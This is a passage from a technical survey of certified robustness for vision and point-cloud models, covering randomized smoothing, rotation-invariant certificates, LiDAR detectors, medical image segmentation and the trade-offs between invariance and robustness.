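Suppose a flat car side, 4.5 m long, faces a scanner whose beams are parallel and 7 cm apart, which is about the spacing at 20 m of beams that leave a scanner 0.2° apart. One row of beams hits the side at 65 points. If the side turns by 5° about its middle, the same 65 beams still hit it, but the points are now 7.03 cm apart along the surface, so the new scan is not an exact rotated copy of the old one.

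The raw distance between the two scans is 0.93 m, and the best rotation reduces it to 0.04 m. With σ = 0.1 m and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.233 m, so an orbit-based certificate covers this turn but ordinary randomized smoothing does not. In this case, a small change of viewpoint acts like a rotation plus a small measurement error, and the orbit-based region includes such changes.

Once the side of the car has turned by more than 5.4°, the two outermost beams miss it. The new matrix has 63 rows instead of 65, and neither certificate applies because neither defines a distance between clouds of different sizes. After a quarter turn, the beams hit the back of the car at about 25 points, none of which are on the surface captured in the first scan. Another vehicle in front of the car can hide a block of points.

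Shifts cause similar problems. Doubling the distance to a car halves the number of beams that hit it both horizontally and vertically, so only about a quarter of the points remain. Centring the points at the origin makes a model exactly invariant to shifting all the recorded points together, but the centre of the recorded points is not the centre of the car. For a car 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, the two centres are 0.9 m apart when the scanner records only the side, and 2.25 m apart when it records only the back.

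Reordering a scan's points is still an exact symmetry, and so is changing the coordinate system of a finished scan. Rotating a 360-degree scanner about its vertical axis is nearly a symmetry, because the same surfaces stay visible and only the beam positions change. The experiments with invariance-aware certificates did not test any of this, because they used digits and computer-designed shapes. Points sampled from the whole surface of such a shape include sides that no single scan could reach.

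### Points that appear, disappear or move

Certificates that count altered points can apply even when the original and altered clouds differ in size. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random subsets of a cloud and takes a majority vote. Altered points affect only the subsets that contain them. The paper proves that the prediction stays the same if the number of moved, added or deleted points is below a bound.

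A simple version of the argument shows how the bound depends on the type of change. Let p be the share of subsets for which the network gives the top class, and let a be the probability that a random subset contains none of the r altered points. Moving r points leaves the top class with a share of at least p − (1 − a), because the network's output can change only on subsets that contain a moved point. Deleting the points leaves only the subsets that never contained them, and the top class has a share of at least (p − (1 − a))/a among these. If points are added, a random subset of the enlarged cloud avoids them with some probability a′, and the top class has a share of at least a′p.

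The table applies these bounds to a cloud of 1,024 points, subsets of 16 points and p = 0.95.

| Change | Condition for the same prediction | Largest number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | p − (1 − a) > ½ | 37 |
| Added | a′p > ½ | 41 |
| Deleted | (p − (1 − a))/a > ½ | 136 |

These guarantees allow a moved point to land anywhere, so they cover large errors such as stray reflections, but not the turned car side, where 64 of the 65 points move slightly.

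If the network that classifies the subsets is exactly rotation-invariant, so is the vote, because a random subset of a rotated cloud is a rotated random subset of the original. The orbit-based argument then extends the guarantee to scans that are both rotated and missing some points. Adding Gaussian noise to each subset would also cover small movements of the points. In the car example, a turn of 10° removes two points and leaves the other 63 a total of 0.16 m from their old positions after alignment. Suppose subsets of 16 points with σ = 0.1 m give a vote share of p = 0.99. Losing the two points can lower this share to 0.982, and the movement can then lower it to 0.71. The prediction is still safe, provided the network can recognise a car from 16 noisy points.

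*PointCert* (2023) provides a deterministic guarantee against the same kinds of changes. It divides the points into groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters them as if at random, then classifies each group and takes a majority vote. If each point belongs to one group, adding or deleting a point can change at most one vote, and moving a point can change at most two. But if the rule depends on the coordinates, rotating the cloud puts its points into different groups. The vote may then change even if the network is rotation-invariant, so the orbit-based extension fails.

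### A disputed certificate for scanned objects

FreqCert, the voting method in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, aims to guarantee robustness to small movements of all the points. It builds a graph by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours, then computes the graph's Fourier basis, a set of patterns that vary slowly or quickly from point to point. A point's dominant frequency is the frequency of the pattern in which its entry is largest. FreqCert draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each mostly from one frequency band, and takes a majority vote over the groups' predictions.

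On ModelNet40, the paper reports some certified predictions up to a total movement of 0.12, or about 0.004 per point if all 1,024 points move equally. It also reports that randomized smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02, but the paper tested smoothing only with σ = 0.5, which is too much noise for these clouds. Schuchardt and colleagues had certified distances of up to about 0.8 with σ = 0.25 for the same type of network on the same data.

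The paper also tests FreqCert on ScanObjectNN, which contains 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 categories. It reports that FreqCert again did better than smoothing, but that its certified accuracy fell faster than on ModelNet40. The paper attributes the faster fall to noise, occlusion and misalignment. The text describes a version of the dataset with background clutter and partly hidden objects, but the results are labelled as coming from a version with objects only, so it is unclear how much occlusion the experiment included.

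The proof has more serious problems. It is meant to show that small movements leave every point in the same groups, but the conclusion that the groups' votes stay the same would not follow. The points within each group have still moved, and the network could change its answer on them. One step also relies on the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. The final radius is K/2 times the radius that the paper's own limit for single points supports, where K is the number of frequencies. This is a factor of 64 when K = 128. Until someone repairs the proof, the reported radii are not guarantees.

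### LiDAR detectors

A driving system has to find objects in a scan as well as classify them. Its detector returns a list of boxes, and a small change in the scan can move, remove or add a box. A majority vote over class labels does not directly apply to such lists.

Several recent studies measure the robustness of LiDAR detectors without certifying it. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tests six detectors with attacks of increasing strength, because a single successful attack reveals little about a detector's robustness: the detector may be weak or the attack unusually strong. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) finds that few earlier studies attacked LiDAR-only detectors, and that those used older models. In its own tests, detectors that do not start from preset box shapes were especially easy to attack.

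*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains detectors on scans with simulated extreme weather. On corrupted scans from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, this raised one detector's average precision for cars by 3.32 percentage points. Such gains apply only to the kinds of corruption in the test.

### Why image rotations do not form a group

A digital image stores brightness only at fixed grid positions. After a rotation by 30°, most of the new grid positions fall between old ones, so software has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For a shift along a single row of pixels, the average uses only the two nearest.

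| Operation | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Shift right by half a pixel | 0, 0, ½, ½, 0 |
| Shift right by another half pixel | 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Shift right by one whole pixel at once | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

When pixel values are interpolated, two half-pixel shifts do not give the same result as one whole-pixel shift, and shifting back by half a pixel does not restore the original. Rotations behave the same way. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows that turning an image by 15° twice gives a different image from turning it by 30° once. Schuchardt and colleagues' definition of robustness requires transformations that combine exactly and have inverses, and interpolated rotations meet neither requirement.

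Making a network exactly invariant to interpolated rotations would not solve the problem. Rotating an image back and forth many times blurs away almost all its detail, and the network would have to give the blurred image the same class as the sharp one. Two images from different classes could therefore become almost identical while the network still had to tell them apart, so it could not be robust to small changes in the blurred images.

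Rotating a square image by a quarter turn, or reflecting it along its rows, columns or diagonals, only moves pixels to new grid positions. These operations generate a group of eight exact transformations. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel preserves this symmetry, so the orbit-based certificate applies unchanged. But it adds at most seven balls to the certified region, whereas rotation by every angle would add infinitely many.

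Rectangular images allow fewer exact transformations than square ones, because a quarter turn exchanges height and width. Medical volumes have a similar limitation. In a CT scan with pixels 0.7 mm wide and slices 3 mm apart, a quarter turn within the slice plane is exact, but one that swaps a direction in that plane with the direction across slices requires interpolation.

### Smoothing over the angle

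A model that may change its answer under rotation can still have a guarantee for a range of angles. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate the image by a random angle before each vote, instead of adding noise to its pixels. If the angle has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and rotations combine exactly, the prediction stays the same for every rotation by less than

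σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, the certified angle is 38°. The proof is the standard randomized smoothing proof in one dimension. Rotating the input by γ and then by a random angle β is the same as rotating it by β + γ, so the attack only shifts the centre of the noise.

Interpolation breaks this equality. If R_β denotes rotation by β with interpolation, the error is the difference between R_β(R_γ(x)) and R_{β+γ}(x), and its norm has to stay below some bound E. Fischer and colleagues use ordinary randomized smoothing to make the inner classifier robust to any pixel change with norm up to E. The classifier then gives the same answer for both images, so the formula for the angle is valid again. If the bound E can fail with probability ρ, they subtract ρ from p.

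The method places one vote inside another, which takes a lot of computation. For a handwritten digit, it uses 200 random angles and 10,000 noisy copies at each, or about two million network runs. These took about 22 seconds on a computer with two graphics cards.

Fischer and colleagues estimate E in several ways, and the meaning of the guarantee depends on which they use. They can estimate one bound from training images, which holds for a stated share of new images, such as 99%. They can also compute E separately for each test image, which gives smaller bounds but requires the unrotated original. A deployed system usually has only the image it receives, which someone may already have rotated.

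When rotation involves interpolation, rotating the received image x′ again may not restore the original, so certifying all further rotations of x′ is not enough. Ordinary certified balls avoid this problem because a large enough ball around x′ contains the original. For rotations, Fischer and colleagues work backwards from x′ to a range of possible values for each pixel of the original, and bound the error over all these values. For 81% of digits that an attack had rotated by up to 10°, they certified that the prediction matched the one for the original. They gave no such results for larger images.

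### Checking a fine grid of angles

Li and colleagues use the approach described earlier for point clouds, in which certified balls around rotated copies of the input must cover every angle in between. They add ordinary Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of smoothing over the angle.

The difficult part is proving that the balls leave no gaps. Let g(α) be the squared distance between the image turned by α and the nearest certified copy on one side. Li and colleagues compute g at a second, much finer set of angles. They also derive a limit L on how fast g can change, which is larger for images with strong contrast far from the centre. Between two fine angles a and b that are h apart, g cannot exceed

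(g(a) + g(b))/2 + Lh.

Computing g requires only the images, so the network runs only at the coarse angles. For CIFAR-10 images, with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones per interval, calculating the distance bound took less than two seconds.

The table compares certified accuracy from both papers. Fischer and colleagues' results come from the version with a separate error bound for each original image. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary network under Li and colleagues' strongest attacks.

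| Images and range of rotation | Fischer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ±50° | 82% | 97.4% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 37% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 22% | 63.6% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 16% | 30.4% | 37.0% |

The networks and training methods differ, so the certificates alone do not explain the gap. But Li and colleagues' method has an advantage on large images, because it can shrink the distance between neighbouring copies by checking more angles, whereas the interpolation error E depends on the image. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues found an average E of 0.86, even after blurring the images and masking their corners. They estimated this error from randomly sampled rotations, so their 16% does not cover every rotation in the range.

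On ImageNet, the ordinary network is 37.0% accurate under attack, and Li and colleagues' smoothed network is 37.8% accurate. Smoothing adds little resistance to known attacks here, but it provides a proof of robustness for 30.4% of the images. The ordinary network classifies 74.4% of unrotated images correctly.

Li and colleagues also certified 26.6% of ImageNet images against a combination of rotations of up to 30°, brightness changes of up to 20% and an arbitrary pixel change of norm up to 0.05. This region resembles an orbit-based one because it contains a transformation followed by an arbitrary perturbation, but here the transformation and the perturbation both have fixed limits.

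### Rotations of point clouds and the role of invariance

Point clouds need no interpolation, because rotating a point just gives it new coordinates. *TPC* can therefore use the formula for angles directly when the axis is fixed. Rotations about different axes still combine exactly, but their angles do not add. For example, two 10° rotations about perpendicular axes combine into a rotation of about 14.1°, not 20°. Using a finite set of test rotations, *TPC* certified 69.2% of objects for rotations of up to 10° about any axis.

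The method also covers changes that are not symmetries of the object, such as twisting. For twists of up to 20° about the vertical axis, it certified 83.8% of objects, compared with 20.3% for the white-box method 3DCertify. However, all these transformations keep every point, so they do not include occlusion. The guarantee therefore covers rotating the coordinates of a scanned car, but not scanning the car again after it has turned.

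If a point-cloud network is exactly rotation-invariant, smoothing over the angle adds nothing, because the prediction is already the same at every angle. Angle certificates don't require the model to be symmetric, but the range of angles they cover has to be established separately for each input.

For square images, exact invariance and certification can be combined. Suppose a network is exactly invariant to quarter turns and has a certificate for every rotation of up to 45° in either direction. Any larger rotation is one of these followed by quarter turns, and bilinear interpolation gives the same pixels either way, so the prediction is certified at every angle. The certificate therefore has to cover only 45° in each direction instead of 180°. This suits tissue slides, although each guarantee would cover only digitally rotated copies. A new scan of the turned slide also differs in focus,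 lighting and sensor noise.

### Certified segmentation of medical images

In medical segmentation, a model labels each pixel, for example as lung or background. *SegCertify*, the method in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), certifies each pixel's label with a separate vote over noisy copies of the whole image. Some pixels, often at the edges of an object, get inconsistent votes. As *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains, the method abstains on a pixel if the probability of its top label is below a threshold τ, so a few uncertain pixels do not invalidate the guarantee for the rest.

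The threshold τ also sets the certified radius, which is σΦ⁻¹(τ) for every pixel that passes, or 0.67σ when τ = 0.75. An image of 512 × 512 pixels requires 262,144 tests. If each test has a 0.001 chance of error, they could produce up to 262 false certificates on average. The method therefore uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.001. With 100 noisy copies, the strictest test under this correction requires 97 matching votes rather than 75.

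In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They describe their work as the first to certify medical segmentation. Before segmenting each copy, they remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They scale the noisy image to match the step at which the diffusion model expects that amount of noise, then run the model once. Neither the diffusion model nor the segmentation network needs training on noisy medical images. The certificate remains valid because smoothing treats the two networks together as the base model.

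They measure accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives certified Dice scores for the ResUNet++ network.

| Structure | Radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 | Radius 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
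| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Scores stay high for large organs, but adding noise and then removing it erases the fine detail that defines the clavicles. Without noise, the same network scores 0.93 on clavicles. Colonoscopy images are also difficult, with a score of 0.45 at radius 0.34. The lung, heart and clavicle scores come from a test set of about 49 X-rays, a fifth of a collection of 247.

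SegCertify without the diffusion model scored slightly higher on the X-rays at radius 0.17, with 0.96 for lungs. At radius 0.67, its score fell to 0.07. Part of this drop comes from a mismatch in noise, because Laousy and colleagues trained its network with σ = 0.25 and tested it with σ = 1.0.

These radii are small compared with many real changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.67 allows every pixel of a 512 × 512 greyscale image to change by 0.0013, about a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. It also allows a single pixel to change by 0.67. A slight rotation or a different exposure can easily change the image by more than this radius.

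Changing a model's predictions for many pixels at once is harder than changing each separately, because a single altered image has to cause all the errors. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) use this in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* to strengthen guarantees for segmentation. For each part of the output, they add weak noise to nearby parts of the image and stronger noise farther away. An attacker then has to divide the permitted change between different parts of the image. They did not test medical images. The uneven noise can also break the symmetry under quarter turns unless its pattern turns with the image.

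Laousy and colleagues do not use invariance. Their skin lesion and colonoscopy images would suit it, since neither kind has a fixed upward direction. The versions they use are rectangular, which rules out quarter turns, but half turns and reflections along the rows or columns would still be exact. We could run the denoiser and the segmentation network on all four versions of each noisy image, turn or reflect the class scores back, and average them. The base model would then be exactly equivariant, and each pixel's certificate would extend to all four orientations of the image. This would take about four times as much computation.

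## Can invariance weaken a model or certify the wrong answer?

Building an invariance into a model lets one certificate cover every transformed copy of an input. It can also make the model less stable under noise, although training can remove much of this instability. The model may also ignore a difference that matters, such as the one between a drug and its mirror image. Its certificates are then still valid, but they guarantee the same answer for inputs that need different ones.

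### A larger guarantee and a more stable model

In the experiments with invariance-aware certificates, the gain in certified robustness came entirely from the proof, so the results do not show that invariance makes a model more stable. Schuchardt and Günnemann write that their work is meant only to bound how robust a given model is, not to resolve a possible trade-off between invariance and robustness.

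Invariance can shrink the certified radius even as it extends the certificate to rotations. Suppose that with σ = 0.1, an ordinary network gives the top class on 99% of noisy copies of a point cloud, and a rotation-invariant network does so on 90%. The ordinary network has a certified radius of 0.233, measured on the raw coordinates, while the invariant network has a radius of only 0.128, measured after alignment. If the points move by a total of 0.2 with no overall rotation, only the ordinary network's certificate covers the change. Rotating a cloud of norm 10.67 by 2° moves it by 0.37, which is outside the ordinary network's radius, but the invariant network's certificate still covers it because alignment removes the rotation.

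### The evidence for a trade-off in 2021

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Have It All?*, trained image classifiers on increasingly large random rotations. The classifiers became more accurate on rotated images but easier to fool with small pixel changes. Training against increasingly large pixel attacks had the reverse effect. Schuchardt and Günnemann point out that this study did not test models that are invariant by design, so it shows a trade-off between two kinds of training.

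In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied how invariance itself affects robustness. In one of their examples, the two classes are a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Suppose that grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, and that both dots are at the same pixel of a 28 × 28 image. A linear classifier that uses only this pixel has its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image.

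A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. Darkening every pixel by 1/784 ≈ 0.0013 brings the average of the white-dot image to zero. This change has a norm of 1/28 ≈ 0.036, so invariance has shrunk the distance to the boundary 28-fold. Singla and colleagues proved that some very wide shift-invariant networks also have linear boundaries in this example, and found that shift invariance reduced robustness on real images too.

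The linear boundary causes most of the loss of robustness in this example, and invariance alone causes much less. Another shift-invariant classifier could compare the image with white and black dots in every position and choose the class of the nearest one. A white dot and a black dot in different positions are √2 apart, so this classifier's boundary is √2/2 ≈ 0.71 from each image. No shift-invariant classifier can do better for both classes. But if the task includes dots in every position, the same limit applies to any classifier that labels them all correctly, invariant or not.

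### Equivariant image networks under attack

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariance makes image classifiers harder to attack. They replaced the first layer of an ordinary convolutional network with two parallel branches, one ordinary and one equivariant to 90-degree rotations. A second version added a third branch for changes of scale. They tested the networks with one-step and multi-step gradient attacks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The three-branch network was the most robust of their five main designs. A 10-layer network made only of equivariant layers was 64.96% accurate under the multi-step attack when each pixel could change by up to 0.01.

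The gains depended heavily on the design. Two other 10-layer networks with equivariant layers fell below 15% accuracy under stronger one-step attacks and to almost zero under multi-step ones. Wang and colleagues also perturbed images that already contained noise, blur, fog or other corruption. With perturbations of up to 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.28% accuracy and the two-branch network averaged 13.59%. The three-branch network, which was the best on uncorrupted photographs, averaged 2.95%.

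The paper also claims tighter "certified" bounds from CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), but these bounds are estimates. CLEVER divides the gap between two class scores by an estimate of the gap's steepest slope near the input, whereas the Lipschitz certificates described earlier use a proven upper limit on the slope. If the gap is 2 and the estimated slope is 4, the radius is 0.5. If the true slope reaches 10 somewhere nearby, the slope argument guarantees only a radius of 0.2.

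The paper's theorem about these bounds shows that the slope is equally steep at every rotated copy of an image. The slope can still be steep, because a network that is fragile for upright images could be just as fragile at every other angle. The theorem also requires an equivariant network, and a network with an ordinary branch is generally not equivariant to rotation.

### Rotation-invariant point-cloud networks under noise

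*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compared ten point-cloud networks on five datasets. Three (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv) describe each point relative to axes computed from its neighbours, so their features do not depend on the object's orientation. Two others, VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN, are rotation-equivariant versions of PointNet and DGCNN.

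The table shows accuracy on 300 ModelNet40 objects from ten classes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate, for objects scaled to a sphere of radius 1. The last column gives accuracy under the same noise after a different kind of training.

| Network | Rotation symmetry built in | Rotated by 120° | With noise | With noise, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | No | 61.0% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
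| DGCNN | No | 65.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| PointMLP | No | 86.7% | 58.0% | 85.0% |
| RIConv | Yes | 90.3% | 43.7% | 82.3% |
| RIConv++ | Yes | 92.3% | 30.3% | 83.0% |
| RISurConv | Yes | 86.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| VN-PointNet | Yes | 84.7% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much noise changes a network's embedding, the list of numbers from which it computes the class. They compared the cosine similarity between clean and noisy embeddings at the weakest and strongest noise levels, σ = 0.005 and σ = 0.05. On four of the five datasets, the three rotation-invariant networks were among the most sensitive. On the fifth, which contains scans of building interiors, the most sensitive network was PointNet++, which has no built-in rotation invariance.

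PointNet and DGCNN allow a closer comparison because each has an equivariant counterpart. In nine of the ten pairings of network and dataset, the equivariant version's embedding changed more under noise than the ordinary version's. The paper reports that embeddings also become less stable when an ordinary network first aligns each cloud by PCA. Schuchardt and Günnemann's certified models use PCA to achieve invariance, so they may also have lost some stability.

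The extra training asks the network to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of an object. It minimises

L = L_class + 0.5 · Σ (1 − cos(z(x), z(T(x)))).

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss, z(x) is the embedding, and the sum runs over three altered copies T(x): one rotated, one noisy and one with part of its surface hidden. Training with this loss raised RIConv++'s accuracy under noise from 30.3% to 83.0%, so its fragility was not an unavoidable result of its invariance. RISurConv's accuracy on clean objects fell in all three training runs, but introducing the new loss term gradually prevented this.

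After this training, the best ordinary network, PointMLP, and the best invariant one, RIConv++, both averaged 82.3% on ModelNet40-C, a separate test with 15 kinds of corruption. Networks used for randomized smoothing are normally trained on noisy inputs too, so the much lower scores before this training probably overstate how much invariance weakens certified models.

Training a model to handle rotation from examples can also reduce its accuracy. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained DGCNN on a much wider range of rotations, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under noise.

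The same experiments raise doubts about whether all the built-in invariances are exact. Chowdhury and colleagues rotated the 300 objects in 10° steps about several axes. VN-PointNet's accuracy was 87.3% every time, as exact invariance requires, but RIConv++'s varied between 90.7% and 94.7%, so at least 12 objects received different predictions in different orientations. The cause might be random sampling inside the network, in which case an orbit-based certificate would still be valid if the class probabilities stayed the same at every angle. If the cause is rounding errors or ties between neighbours, the certificate could be invalid. Chowdhury and colleagues call the invariance exact because a statistical test found no average change in the embedding, but such a test cannot prove exactness.

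### Fragile invariant features

Invariance restricts which features a model can use, but the remaining features may be fragile. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, studied this in an image classifier designed for a quantum computer. It samples pixels on concentric rings, so a rotation by one step moves each value to the next position on its ring. The classifier's prediction can depend only on products of pixel values, summed around the rings:

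C(r, r′, k) = Σ x(r, a) · x(r′, a − k).

Here x(r, a) is the pixel at position a on ring r, k is an offset, and the sum runs over all positions a. Rotating the image reorders the terms without changing the sum.

Krumtünger and colleagues altered images to fool ordinary networks, then tested those images on the quantum model. The model was vulnerable mainly where it relied on the average brightness of each ring. This resembles the dot example, where a shift-invariant linear classifier could use only the image's average brightness. Removing the ring averages from the quantum model's final measurement made it substantially more robust. This result covers one quantum design and attacks made without access to it, but it shows that two models with the same symmetry can differ greatly in robustness.

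### When the model ignores a difference that matters

If a model is invariant to a transformation τ that changes the correct answer for an input x, it gives x and τx the same answer, so at least one prediction is wrong. Reducing the certified radius doesn't help, because the distance between x and τx after alignment is zero, so even the smallest orbit-based region around x contains τx.

| Question | Invariance of the model | Inputs it cannot tell apart |
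|---|---|---|
| Is this molecule an opioid? | Rotation, shift and reflection | A drug and its mirror image |
| Which digit is this? | Every rotation in the plane | A 6 and the same shape upside down |
| Which lung has collapsed? | Left–right reflection | A collapse on the left and its mirror image on the right |
| Is this person standing? | Every rotation in space | The same body upright and lying down |

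Dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine, is the mirror image of levomethorphan, a strong opioid. Distances between corresponding atoms are the same in both, so a model that uses only distances and chemical elements must give the same output for both. To distinguish them, a model needs a quantity that changes sign under reflection, such as the determinant of the positions of three neighbours of a carbon atom relative to it. If the neighbours lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the determinant is 1. In the mirror image, the first neighbour lies at (−1, 0, 0) and the determinant is −1, although no distance has changed.

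A model can also be invariant to reflection by accident. Schuchardt and Günnemann's PCA-based models average over all eight combinations of axis directions. A mirrored cloud produces the same eight poses as the original, so these models' outputs don't change under reflection or rotation. This hardly matters for recognising chairs and tables, but for drug molecules the average should include only the four poses that rotations can produce.

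Schuchardt and Günnemann avoided the problem with 6 and 9 by merging the two classes. Otherwise, their test could have counted it as a success when a model classified a 6 correctly and still labeled it 6 after it was turned upside down, even though it then looks like a 9. Certified accuracy measures correctness only at the original test input and assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the certified region.

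Whether left and right matter in a chest image depends on the question. A model that only reports whether a lung has collapsed may be able to ignore reflection, but one that also reports which lung cannot. A reflection-invariant model also cannot detect situs inversus, a rare condition in which the internal organs are mirrored.

For road scenes, invariance to a smaller group of rotations can solve the problem. Turning a person about the vertical axis does not change whether they are standing, but tipping them over does. Schuchardt and Günnemann's theorem also covers such groups, so a model invariant only to rotation about the vertical axis can still have an orbit-based certificate. Its certified region includes the person facing any direction but does not automatically include the person lying down.

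### Excessive invariance

A model can also ignore relevant differences without being designed to. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used networks that can be run backwards. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining information from another, then reconstructed an image from the combination. This let them change what an image showed without changing the network's class scores.

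The quantum classifier has an additional invariance of this kind. In an image with a single ring of four pixels, the values (3, 1, 1, 1) describe one bright pixel and (2, 2, 0, 2) describe one dark pixel. No rotation turns one pattern into the other, but the sums C for offsets 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 8, 8 and 8 for both. The classifier therefore gives both patterns the same output, although its designers only wanted it to ignore rotation. A model may be invariant to more than the symmetries its designers built in.

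Training or certifying a model for robustness can also make it ignore changes that alter the correct class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign them a different class. Some models with certified robustness provably kept their original predictions, which were now wrong. The certificates were valid, but the regions they covered included images of other classes.

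The distance between objects that need different answers limits how large their correct certified radii can be. Suppose two such objects are a distance d apart after alignment. If their certified radii add up to more than d, the certified regions overlap, so the model must give both objects the same prediction and at least one prediction is wrong. For example, if d is 0.4 and both radii are 0.233, we know there is an error but can't tell from the certificates which object is misclassified. Alignment can only reduce d, so the limit is at least as strict for an invariant model. If a drug and its mirror image need different answers, d is 0 for a reflection-invariant model, and no positive radius can be correct for both.

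### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. They describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, but that input need not be a successful attack. If an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may instead bound the distance back to the correct class. They conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

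This objection applies to invariant models too, since an orbit-based certificate for a wrong prediction also covers every rotated copy of the input. The objection is weaker when the change to the input is known to be smaller than the certified radius of the altered input, as in the earlier example of a laboratory's measurement error. The original and altered inputs then have the same prediction, so the change cannot have caused an error, though the prediction may still be wrong for both. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the prediction constant when such a limit holds, but a deployed system often cannot confirm the limit.

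They also warn that certificates based on ordinary distances are unlikely to cover geometric attacks such as rotations and shifts. Orbit-based certificates cover the transformations in the model's symmetry group, but not bending an object, hiding part of it or scanning it from another side.

Invariance does little to help when the limit on an attacker's changes is measured differently from the certificate's radius. For a cloud of 1,024 points, a Euclidean radius of 0.233 allows all 3,072 coordinates to change by the same amount only up to 0.233/√3,072 ≈ 0.0042. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.01 can therefore leave the certified region, even though no point moves far. Alignment removes only the part of this change that acts like a rotation or shift.

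Certificates can help an attacker by revealing where a search for a harmful input would be useless. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. This risk matters for a malware or toxin screening service, but much less for a laboratory checking whether its own measurement errors could change a result.

Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little without context, since a ball of radius 2 might contain every example in one dataset and only one in another. For molecules, the aligned distance at least has a physical unit, so a laboratory can compare it with its measurement error. Cullen and colleagues also criticise the field's reliance on a few standard datasets and on research code that isn't ready for real use. Both criticisms apply to invariance-aware certificates. The main experiments used handwritten digits and computer-designed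 objects, and a small implementation error can break the exact invariance that the proof requires.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a limited guarantee does not necessarily improve security, because people may mistake it for complete protection and neglect other safeguards. Invariance could add to this risk, because a certificate for "every orientation" sounds broader than it is. For a cloud of 1,024 points, it may hold only if each point moves by less than one hundredth of the object's size.
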